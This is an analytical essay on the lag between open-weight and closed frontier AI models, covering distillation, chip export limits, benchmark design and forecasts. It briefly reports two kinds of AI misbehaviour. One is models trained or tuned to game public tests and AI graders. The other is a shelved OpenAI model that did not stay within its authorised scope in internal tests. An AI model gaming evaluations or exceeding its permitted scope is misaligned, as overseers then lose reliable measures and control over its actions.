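Computing power explains part of the difference between the two groups. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, and its speculative estimate for GPT-5 is about eleven times as much. If the compute needed to reach a given level falls tenfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the compute should reach that level a year later. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 in less than six months. Either efficiency was improving much faster than tenfold a year, or Moonshot was able to use some of what others had already discovered.

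A follower can learn a lot just from knowing what worked. In SemiAnalysis's account, a frontier laboratory finds a new approach and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and copy it. Published research sometimes lets them start early. Before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it had published research on rewarding a model for each step of its reasoning, and by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing work on letting models compute for longer before they answer. DeepSeek therefore had a fair idea of which approaches to try well before o1 came out.

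Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can help developers catch up faster. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as a legitimate and common technique, which laboratories use to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

Anthropic's counts of suspected distillation have grown quickly. In February it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that the company later accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating another 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June, through more than 25,000 accounts. By September Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected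 campaigns. The Alibaba figures average roughly 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might generate, which helps explain why such accounts are hard to spot.

These are a competitor's own figures, and part of the growth may come from better detection. Moonshot denies that distillation was behind Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture. Reuters found some outside evidence of distillation in general. According to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese developers train models on the answers of ChatGPT and other American systems. None of this evidence shows how many months distillation saves.

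American laboratories now try to detect and block the accounts, and they hide their models' full reasoning, which is the most useful part to train on. These defences seem to have had some effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November Reuters report carried by The Business Times, cites people familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot who said the defences had slowed both companies. One of these people also said that Moonshot had switched to distilling models from Google and Meta.

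That switch suggests a limit on what the defences can achieve, because a developer that loses access to the best model can learn from the next best and falls behind only by roughly the gap between the two. In the spring of 2026 that gap was about two months for Meta and zero for Google. Anthropic and OpenAI can't do much about this alone, so the defences will hold back Chinese developers for longer only if nearly every laboratory close to the frontier adopts them.

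### Access to chips

The United States has required licences to ship Nvidia's H100 chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required data centres outside the US to have a licence to provide companies based in China with more computing power than about 750 H100s. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators who already provide such services have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, and that officials will decide case by case.

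The threshold is low for a company that trains flagships. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training runs often achieve around 40% of that. At this rate, 750 H100s would need more than seven months to repeat Kimi K2.5's training and about a year to repeat DeepSeek V4 Pro's, which Epoch estimates took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Lower-precision arithmetic could shorten both times considerably, but newer flagships are larger, such as Z.ai's planned GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters. Garcia Herrero (2026) judges in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the threshold covers almost any AI data centre.

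This hurts some developers more than others. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely most on overseas data centres, while others mix Nvidia chips with domestic ones. A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that capacity inside China could not make up for a complete loss of access abroad. Moonshot has been looking to rent computing power in Europe. It could also look in the US, because the rule still lets Chinese companies lease data centres there, a loophole that The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* points out.

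Early signs suggest that Chinese demand for rented chips has fallen. In *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, the head of the startup Liquid Compute says that Asian data centres are trying to sell spare capacity to American buyers. His company's index shows that the hourly price of an Nvidia B300 fell 7% in November, to $7.19. But he also says that the price was already falling in October, before the government announced the rule, and it was still more than 50% above its level a year earlier. This account comes from one company that does business in the market.

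Domestic chips are the main long-term alternative. In August 2025 DeepSeek had to delay a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). DeepSeek and Z.ai have since worked with Huawei on systems built around its Ascend processors. The hardware is still far behind Nvidia's. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT does 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

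The formula for a follower with less compute can be used to estimate roughly how much longer a developer would wait to reach a given level if it lost computing power. Losing half would add three to four months if the compute needed for that level falls 10-fold to 16-fold a year, and almost eight months if it falls threefold. Losing two thirds would add five to six months at the faster rates and a year at the threefold rate.

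There are good reasons to doubt that restrictions work so mechanically. Hindustan Times' *China’s Z.ai and America’s Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an opinion piece from August 2025, argued that Z.ai had produced a competitive model, GLM-4.5, about six months after Washington put it on a trade blacklist. Part of the argument is weak because it emphasizes that the model runs on only eight Nvidia chips, which is little evidence of how many Z.ai needed to train it. But the company did keep pace afterwards. GLM-5 was about ten months behind the frontier and GLM-5.1 about eight, and CAISI's tests put GLM-5.2 six months behind. Nobody can tell how much closer Z.ai would have been without the blacklist.

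### Nine months or 64 days

In late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* warned that the Chinese lag, then three to six months, could grow to as much as nine. It gives no source or method for the nine-month figure. It cites Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index scores of 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, but that gap is in points, not months, and the index's tests had just changed. It also cites an Epoch finding that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

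The Reuters report behind much of the coverage cites unnamed sources on release dates and does not give a lag. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the new rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. One source thought Kimi K4 might not arrive until the middle of 2027.

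Those dates allow a rough estimate of the average daily lag, which is the lag on release day plus half the interval between releases. Kimi K3 was three months behind at release, so the average would be about six months with a release every six months, and about nine with one every twelve. Nine months is a reasonable estimate if Moonshot is the only Chinese developer, releases nothing between flagships and is no further behind on release day than before. The first two conditions are false, since Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro less than four months after K3, and Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, in November. Z.ai claims it performs like models three or four times the size. The third may prove optimistic if the restrictions also make each new model weaker.

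Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag is based on an actual model with a published score, so it is better evidence about autumn 2026 than any of the forecasts. But it depends on a single index. The weights also came out two weeks before the chip rule took effect, so a short lag on 4 November cannot show that the rule will fail.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects defences against distillation to matter sooner than limits on computing power. Developers use other models' outputs in the later stages of training, which produce the intermediate releases, while limits on computing power matter most for the long first stage behind a new flagship. He expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term. If he is right, the effect of the distillation defences will show first in point releases such as a successor to K3.1 Pro, and the effect of the chip rule will become visible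 only when GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 are due.

If no open-weight model beats Kimi K3.1 Pro before 1 July 2027, the lag will reach ten months on that date, because Fable 5.1 passed that level on 1 September 2026. But if any developer publishes the weights of a model as good as Fable 5.2 by early February 2027, the lag will be three months on the day of release.

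## Why the measured gap depends on the test

Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag comes from one of the two indexes Artificial Analysis publishes. On the other, the Intelligence Index, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12 in October 2026, when the company changed the tests. Any estimate of how far open models lag therefore depends on how much of that increase is real.

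### The October revision

Artificial Analysis released version 5 of the index on 27 October. The new version dropped three tests, added two and revised three others. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and GPT-6 Astra followed with 57. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest among open-weight models, with 46, but Moonshot had not yet published its weights.

The best score among models that people could already download was 32, shared by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. For a company that needed to run a model on its own servers that day, the gap was 26 points. The gap roughly halved eight days later, when Moonshot published the weights.

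The same thing happened in July. Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Kimi K3 three points behind the leader but noted that Kimi's weights had not yet been released and that the best downloadable model, GLM-5.2, scored 51 points. The January scores come from *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

| Date and version | Best closed model | Best open model, including announced ones | Best downloadable model |
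|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026, 4.0 | 51 | 42 | 42 |
| July 2026, 4.1 | 60 | 57 | 51 |
| October 2026, 5 | 58 | 46 | 32 |

The rows do not form a trend, because they use different tests. Each row compares models on the same tests, but in two of the three, the measured gap depends heavily on whether a promised download counts as a release.

Artificial Analysis changed the tests to make the tasks more realistic, replace tests that had become too easy, and give developers less room to game the results. A *held-out* test keeps its questions or answers private so that nobody can train a model on them. Held-out tests made up about 20% of version 4.1. Artificial Analysis raised that share to 40% in early September, 45% in version 4.3, and 60% in version 5.

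Five tests make up the 60%: AA-Briefcase (long office projects), FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software), AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge), CritPt (research physics) and AutomationBench-AA (office work across several applications). The public 40% consists of HLE-Diamond, GDP.pdf and two tests of command-line work, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science.

### Tuning or harder questions

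IT之家 attributes the wider gap mainly to developers tuning open models for public questions, which inflated the models' scores on those questions but not on the private ones.

Harder questions could also have widened the gap without any tuning. On the S-shaped curves that Epoch AI fits to benchmarks, the same difference in capability changes scores a lot in the middle of the range and hardly at all near the top. On HLE-Diamond, Opus 5.5 scored 68% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 37%, so Opus had about 3.6 times Kimi's odds of a correct answer. On an easier test where Opus scored 98%, the same odds ratio would put Kimi at 93%, a gap of 5 points instead of 31.

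Strict marking also widens the gap between models. GDP.pdf tests models on questions about long professional documents, using 1,275 criteria across 100 tasks, or about 13 per task. A model passes a task only if it meets every criterion for that task. In September, GPT-6 Astra passed 33.2% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 26.2%. If the criteria were independent, Astra would be meeting about 91.7% of them and Fable 90.0%, so a gap of less than two points in criteria met would become a gap of seven points in tasks passed.

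Most leading models have effort settings that let customers choose how long the model reasons before it answers. Comparing scores across these settings helps estimate how much the new tests stretched the scale, because the settings share one set of trained parameters and tuning to public tests should affect them all in much the same way. IT之家 reports that the difference between the lowest and highest settings grew from 20 points on version 4.3 to 29 on version 5 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and doubled to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol. If the open-weight gap stretched by the same factor of about 1.5 to 2, it would grow from 3 points to between 4.5 and 6, leaving half or more of the 12-point gap unexplained.

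Tuning may explain some of the rest, but the scores on individual tests suggest that it is not the main cause. HLE-Diamond is public and was refined from an exam whose questions developers had been able to study for well over a year, yet Kimi trailed by 31 points on it. That deficit accounts for about 3 of the 12 points. On Terminal-Bench-Science, also public, Kimi scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra 63%. If Opus 5.5 did about as well as Astra, that test accounts for another 4 points, though it is new and developers had had little time to practise on it. Both tests demand specialist knowledge, so part of the wider gap probably comes from the index's new mix of skills.

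On Terminal-Bench 4.0, by contrast, Kimi K3.1 Pro led all models with 67%. The test is public, so tuning could explain that score. Tuning is less likely to explain Kimi K3's result on AA-Briefcase in July, when it came second to Claude Fable 5, because that test is private and Moonshot could not have trained on its questions.

A cleaner experiment would split one test into public and hidden questions of equal difficulty and run every model on both halves. If tuning is the cause, open models' scores will drop more than closed models' on the hidden half. If the new tests are just harder, both groups' scores will drop by the same small amount. Another check is to run last year's closed models on version 5. Harder questions alone would widen the score gaps between models without changing their order, so Kimi would still match the same earlier model and its lag in months would stay the same. If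 tuning is the cause, Kimi would rank lower and its lag would be longer.

### Other tests with hidden questions

Ihle's study of 17 benchmarks found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private questions and 4 to 6 on public ones. Government evaluators, who run the models themselves, have found lags closer to the one on public questions. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was six months behind in general capability and four in cyber. Britain's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The British estimate appears to rest on cyber tasks alone, so it does not rule out a longer lag on other tasks.

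Abstract reasoning may be one area where the lag is longer. The ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles are *semi-private*, which means that ARC Prize does not publish them, but testing a model on its developer's servers requires sending them there. In CAISI's own run, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17 points below Claude Opus 4.6 on these puzzles. A similar official score would add two lags to Ihle's data, one of about five months and one of eight to nine months.

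Freshly written problems offer a different protection, because a model cannot have trained on questions that did not yet exist. FrontierCode 2.0, which the AI coding company Cognition launched on the same day as version 5, has 132 tasks from open-source projects. It tests whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's change, and a change that fails any essential check scores zero.

On a new private coding test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 25.7%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 25.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna 25.2%. The scores differ by four tasks at most, so the four models are effectively tied. Two open models therefore kept up with a Google model that was about a month old, though both trailed Opus 5.5, which led. DeepSeek's model was 18 points behind Argon on the index as a whole, so a buyer who looked only at the overall score would have missed its strength in coding.

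Visitors to Arena (formerly LMArena) also write new questions constantly, but their votes produce yet another estimate of the gap. In the rankings for 16 to 22 November, collected in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon led the general list with 1,527 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 1,482. At those ratings, voters should prefer Carbon only 56% of the time. On the web-page-building list, Kimi was 141 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, which voters should prefer 69% of the time.

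Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had the same general rating as Fable 5.2, released in November. The method used for open-weight models would therefore put Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest flagship, nine months behind the older model. Its other results don't support that conclusion. Voters probably can't tell the two models apart on everyday questions.

### Success half the time

Two models with the same average score can succeed at a given job at different rates, and a business usually needs a success rate above 50%.

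METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The first is roughly twelve times the second, though the comparison is inexact because the two figures come from different sets of tasks. Someone who read only the first figure might give the model a morning's work, when it could be expected to succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of under half an hour.

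The drop from 320 minutes at 50% reliability to 27 minutes at 80% is about 3.6 halvings. If horizons double every four months and METR's fitted curve keeps its slope, frontier models will need about 14 months to reach 80% reliability on tasks they now complete half the time. Reaching 90% would take nearly two years, though this estimate extends the curve well beyond the two measured points. A follower that matches today's frontier at 50% in six months would still be far from doing the same work reliably.

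Average scores can also hide whether a model's failures are predictable. On most tests in the index, Artificial Analysis scores each attempt separately and takes the average. A model that always solves the same 60% of tasks would then score the same as one with a 60% chance of solving each task. But if a task counts only when the model solves it five times in a row, the first model still scores 60% and the second scores about 8%. Artificial Analysis uses this stricter rule for a data-analysis test outside its main index. The first model is much easier to use, because its users can learn which tasks not to give it.

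### The setting behind the score

Leaderboards usually show a model at its best setting, which many customers do not use. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task on version 5 at maximum effort and $0.98 at low effort, IT之家 reports, and it scored 23 points lower at the cheaper setting. The lower score, about 35, turns the closed model's 12-point lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro's published score into an 11-point deficit.

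It also matters what software surrounds a model. In the ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper sibling, Sol, both took ARC-AGI-3 with two different harnesses:

| Harness | Astra | Cost | Sol | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter with OpenAI's memory features | 100.0% | $4,100 | 98.2% | $1,500 |
| Standard | 70.3% | $24,200 | 54.9% | $5,500 |

With the adapter, Sol was less than two points behind Astra. With the standard harness, it was 15 points behind, and both models cost several times as much to run. Someone measuring how soon a cheap tier catches up could therefore use the same test questions and find these two models either level or far apart.

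A fair comparison would fix the budget and the software in advance, as a test of the price claim must. Most published lags come from comparisons that fix neither. They use the best score anyone obtained from each model, and users of the leading model often run it on cheaper settings.

### Failures that averages hide

An average counts all failures equally, although a leaked medical record does much more damage than a wrong date in a summary. In November, Epoch rated GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 equal in general capability. But on the alignment part of GDPx, a SemiAnalysis test of professional work, Astra scored 37.6% and Fable 9.3%. SemiAnalysis attributes much of Astra's gain to healthcare and insurance tasks, where it asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data. A hospital choosing between the two models would care more about that difference than about their scores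 on a general capability index.

Some tests penalise serious failures. On AutomationBench-AA, a model that breaks a rule gets zero for the task, however much of the work it completed. But in the overall score, that zero is indistinguishable from a zero for a task the model never managed to start.

Even when a test's questions are private, its scores can depend on who marks the answers. AI models judge at least part of the work on AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode and GDP.pdf, which together make up 35% of the index. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis spreads the judging across models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce bias towards any one family, but this doesn't correct for any bias that all three share. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at predicting what an AI grader will reward, which might not be what the user wants. The staff of Every, whose complaints about the model's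 writing he quotes, reported that nobody on the team who tried it switched to it. A developer can thus raise a model's score on a held-out test without seeing the questions, by training the model to produce what AI judges reward.

### Models the public cannot use

All these comparisons use the best publicly available models, so they leave out any that developers have withheld or restricted. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 for a restricted group of customers. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. There is no public score for Astra. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI also limits GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in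 the Firefox browser, to approved security customers.

Indexes handle such models inconsistently. Epoch AI lists an "AI co-mathematician" from Google DeepMind as unreleased and gives it no capability score. On 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 as the leader on its most heavily weighted test, while noting that the model was unavailable at the time.

Amazon's Ergo, which matched Claude Fable 5 at release, is an example of how much this can affect the lag. The earliest date below is SemiAnalysis's assumption about when Mythos finished training:

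| Date in 2026 | Event | Time until Ergo's weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February | Anthropic finishes training Mythos (assumed) | 289 days |
| April | Restricted customers get Mythos Preview | 7 to 8 months |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 175 days |
| 1 December | Amazon publishes Ergo's weights | 0 |

The 175-day and 289-day lags are both correct. A customer can use the shorter one to see how long the open alternative took to arrive after the product went on sale, while a government can use the longer one to see how long the capability had existed before anyone could download it.

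Neither tells us how far Amazon's researchers were behind Anthropic's, because Amazon also needed time to release its model. If the leader takes d months from finishing a model to releasing it and the follower takes e months, a public lag of L corresponds to a lag between the laboratories of

L + d − e.

Counting the leader's publication delay but not the follower's exaggerates the gap between them. If Amazon had finished Ergo two months before publishing it, the lag between the laboratories would be about seven and a half months.

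A rival's release can also end a hidden lead before the leading lab releases its own model. scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview at 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which went on sale on 23 April, scored 159.4 in Epoch's May data, with an interval from 155.8 to 167.5, so the two models may have been level. If they were, and Mythos was already that capable in mid-February, Anthropic's hidden lead in general capability lasted about ten weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5 six or seven weeks after that.

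## What a forecaster can infer

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and a model that good will almost certainly not be free to download until after 12 January 2027. That date is 64 days after the release, and 64 days is how long closed models had been at the level of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, when its weights came out. A particular closed model usually stays unmatched for longer than that.

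A more careful forecast takes five steps:

1. Fix the level, the test and the kind of follower.
2. Collect past waits that answer the same question.
3. Include the levels that no follower has reached yet.
4. Widen the range to allow for changes in the test.
5. Write down in advance what would show that the old pattern has broken.

### Fixing the question

For Fable 5.2, a forecaster could ask when someone will publish the weights of a model that scores at least as high on version 1 of the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes this index as an estimate of general capability across the company's tests. It shows each model at its best effort setting.

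Artificial Analysis' better-known Intelligence Index would be a poor choice. On 30 April, according to the company's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), Kimi K2.6 scored 54 and GPT-5.5 led with 60. In June the newer GLM-5.2 scored only 51, although its ECI score is a point higher than Kimi K2.6's. The tests had probably changed in between, so a forecast made in April of when an open-weight model would reach 60 soon referred to a different scale.

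Even in an index built for comparisons over time, scores can change between editions. GPT-5.5 Pro was 7.8 points ahead of Kimi K2.6 in Epoch AI's May 2026 data and 10.7 points ahead in the September data. At the frontier's recent pace, the new estimates alone added about two and a half months to the gap. The question should therefore compare an open-weight model with Fable 5.2 in the same edition of the index, rather than use a fixed threshold of 368, Fable 5.2's score in early December.

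The type of open model matters just as much. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes. In Mozilla's September figures, the best open-weight model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on one graphics processor was 23 points below. A forecast for "open models" could mean any of these, but the one worked through here covers any model with downloadable weights, however much hardware it needs.

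### How long earlier records stood

Raschka's five release lags are 64, 71, 95, 130 and 175 days, with a median of 95. Taken at face value, they imply a 40% chance of a match within three months and a 100% chance within six.

But flagship releases are a favourable sample, because choosing major models, as Raschka did, omits disappointing releases and months without any release. Each count also starts from the release of whichever closed model the new model matched. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old, but it also beat Fable 5, which had been on sale for 148 days. A buyer waiting for an open equivalent of Fable 5 may have waited the full 148 days.

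Larger samples include longer lags. The 23 record-setting open-weight releases that yaroslavvb collected were 2.2 to 9.8 months behind, and Conffab reports lags of roughly three to nine months since mid-2023. But these lags are also measured backward from the follower's release. Answering the question about Fable 5.2 requires times measured forward from the closed model's release.

Epoch AI's September data make it possible to calculate them. Since September 2024, 13 models have set a record on the ECI. By central scores, open-weight models had matched ten of the 13 by 1 September 2026:

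| First open-weight model to match | Records it matched | Days each record had stood |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | o1-mini | 130 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 220, 116 |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | o3, o3-pro | 286, 231 |
| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 243, 182 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex | 240, 217, 161 |
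| None yet | GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5 | 180, 131, 84 so far |

The median wait is 220 days, more than twice the median release lag, using a Kaplan–Meier estimate that includes the unmatched levels. Open-weight models matched none of the records within three months, 37% within six and 89% within nine. Leaving out the three unmatched levels would raise the six-month figure only to 40%, because two of them were still recent.

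The ten completed waits provide fewer than ten independent observations because only five releases ended them. A single delayed model could have lengthened two or three of the waits.

### Probabilities for Claude Fable 5.2

Waits may be shorter on the Progress Index than on the ECI. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on the Progress Index and 133 days behind on the ECI, even though Raschka's Progress Index count ran to the release of the model's weights, which was later than the end date of the ECI count.

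The recent rate of improvement also suggests an earlier match. Fable 5 must have scored between 323 and 337, because it reached Amazon Ergo's level but not Kimi K3.1 Pro's. Anthropic gained 31 to 45 points in the five months from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, or 6 to 9 a month. If open-weight developers improve at that rate, they will close Kimi's 31-point gap between mid-February and early April 2027. Since developers release models at intervals, the first open-weight model to close that gap will probably come out somewhat later.

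Together, the two kinds of evidence support about a 10% chance of a match within three months of Fable 5.2's release, 45% within six, 75% within nine and 90% within twelve. The median date for a match is in late May 2027. These probabilities are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably put the six-month and nine-month figures ten points higher or lower.

The last figure is below 100%, even though open-weight models matched all ten records within ten months. Five releases are too few to rule out a long wait, and Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-4's level only after 497 days. American limits on chips and distillation could also delay the Chinese laboratories that have been the fastest to close the gap.

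For a held-out version of the question, the forecaster could freeze the five private tests in version 5 of the Intelligence Index, with their present weights, and ask when an open-weight model will match Fable 5.2 on those alone. In *How far behind are open models?*, gaps lasted about four months longer on private benchmarks than on public ones. Adding all four months would probably be too much. The Progress Index already draws on some private tests, and government evaluators have found shorter lags than that study did. Adding two months gives the last column here:

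| Deadline | Raschka's release lags | Past records, Kaplan–Meier | Forecast, Progress Index | Forecast, held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February 2027 | 40% | 0% | 10% | 3% |
| 9 May 2027 | 100% | 37% | 45% | 20% |
| 9 August 2027 | 100% | 89% | 75% | 55% |
| 9 November 2027 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 80% |

The median moves from late May to late July. Adding the full four months would lower the chance of a match within a year to about 65%.

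The forecast needs updating if 9 May passes without a match on the Progress Index. The chance of a match in the following three months is then (75 − 45) / (100 − 45), or about 55%.

### What would break the pattern

A new training method could reopen the gap overnight. In the same September data, the best open-weight model was one point behind the frontier on 11 September 2024 and almost eight points behind the next day, when OpenAI released o1-mini. SemiAnalysis considers such a jump the normal start of a new era. The waits in the table come from a period when followers already knew roughly what to copy.

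Followers could also slow down or stop publishing. *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, from the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that recent open-weight models are strong but predicts that closed American laboratories will pull clearly ahead. A forecaster can test this by watching whether any open-weight release beats Kimi K3.1 Pro in the first half of 2027. If none has by July, the 75% probability for 9 August should fall to perhaps 20%, since a developer would then have to close the whole gap in a few weeks.

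A withheld model would distort the forecast less, because the clock for Fable 5.2 starts on its public release.

### Why the cadence does not date general AI

It is tempting to conclude from a six-to-twelve-month cycle that general AI, a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, is only a few cycles away. But the cycle describes where models stand relative to one another. If a follower copies the frontier with a fixed delay L, its score is

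f(t) = F(t − L),

and this holds whether F rises quickly, slowly or not at all. Suppose the frontier is at 160 on the ECI, rising by 14 points a year, and a follower is six months behind at 153. Two years later they could be in very different places:

| Frontier's pace from now on | Frontier | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 188 | 181 |
| 28 points a year | 216 | 202 |
| None | 160 | 160 |

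In all three futures, the follower reaches each level six months after the frontier did, so a forecaster can't tell from that lag alone which future is coming. The score gap closes only when the frontier stalls, so reports that open models have caught up could be evidence against general AI arriving soon.

Predicting when general AI will arrive requires a forecast of frontier scores and a score that would count as general. Epoch AI's trend line projects frontier scores over a short period, reaching about 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% range from 166 to 176. Nobody has established what score would count as general. The lag is useful only once there is a date for the frontier, when it can suggest how long an open-weight version might take to follow. Even then, an error of a few months in the lag hardly matters if the frontier date is uncertain by years.

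### How earlier forecasts have done

Forecasts of test scores have often been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and experienced forecasters, asked what score models would reach in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of very difficult programming-contest problems. Its median expert expected 14%, but models reached 33%.

A small error in timing can produce such a large error in the score, because scores rise fastest in the middle of an S-shaped curve. The odds of success at 33% are about three times those at 14%. In the earlier invented example of steady progress, where the odds rise 7.4-fold each period, a threefold rise takes just over half a period. The experts may have been wrong by months rather than years. It is therefore often safer to forecast the date on which models will reach a given score than the score they will reach by a given date.

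The institute's panel also expected the best 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR's figure had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May. With a doubling every four months, the remaining 18 minutes would take about two weeks, so the panel's date was roughly seven months too late. A forecaster can avoid this mistake by starting from the latest doubling time and justifying any slowdown explicitly. The May figure was for Claude Mythos Preview, which most customers could not use, so the forecasting question should also specify whether restricted models count.

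Predictions about the larger consequences of AI have been wrong in the other direction, expecting change too soon. AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has judged that events are moving more slowly than in the scenario. In the scenario, AI speeds up AI research, so each advance brings the next one closer, and overestimating early progress makes the later predictions increasingly wrong. Forecasters who use such a model should check whether its first milestones were met on time before they trust its later dates.

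On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for "weakly general AI" has also moved later, even though models have beaten expectations on individual tests. One reason may be that the question requires a single system to pass several unrelated tests, so the date depends on whichever test takes longest to pass.

Trends in the lag are especially unreliable. Doubleword fitted a line to lags that had been shrinking since summer 2024, and the line reached zero on a day when the actual lag was 93 days. On the same Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb's data show the lag peaking near ten months in December 2024. A line fitted to data that start near a peak will usually slope down, whether or not the lag keeps shrinking afterward.

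Extrapolating from Mozilla's figures is similarly unreliable, because the date when open-weight models would overtake closed ones depends almost entirely on a small difference between two uncertain rates. Mozilla's fit to METR's time horizons puts open-weight models 4.4 months behind. Their horizons double every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones after about eleven months, in summer 2027. But if closed models' horizons double every four months, as several other estimates suggest, overtaking would take 14 years.

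### When today's best models will run at home

Several people have published predictions of when today's best models will spread. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 gaming card in roughly 18 months, or late 2027, and called that estimate conservative.

By one measure, it took only until August 2026. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which fits on that card when compressed, scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, where GLM-5.2 had scored 51 in June. But it scored only 20 on the index's harder version 5, where the best downloadable models scored 32 in October. Osman didn't specify a test, so whether the prediction came true more than a year early or is still unfulfilled depends on which one is used.

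In a post that Hesamation (2026) reshared, Yuchen Jin predicted that a gaming PC would run "Fable 5-class intelligence" at a decent speed by the end of 2027. His evidence was that a gaming PC ran a 70-billion-parameter model at about 2 tokens a second in 2024 and a 284-billion-parameter model at about 24 in 2026. Hesamation suggested that a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap single-board computer, would run a Mythos-level model by 2027.

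Pateder's *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, from June 2026, is the most detailed of these forecasts. He assumes that open-weight models are about four months behind on benchmarks and that laptop-sized models follow later. He estimates when each level of capability will fit on laptops with different amounts of memory, priced from about $1,000 to about $5,000. He ignores any improvement in the laptops, which makes his dates more cautious. He also expects real-world performance to trail benchmark scores by another 6 to 12 months.

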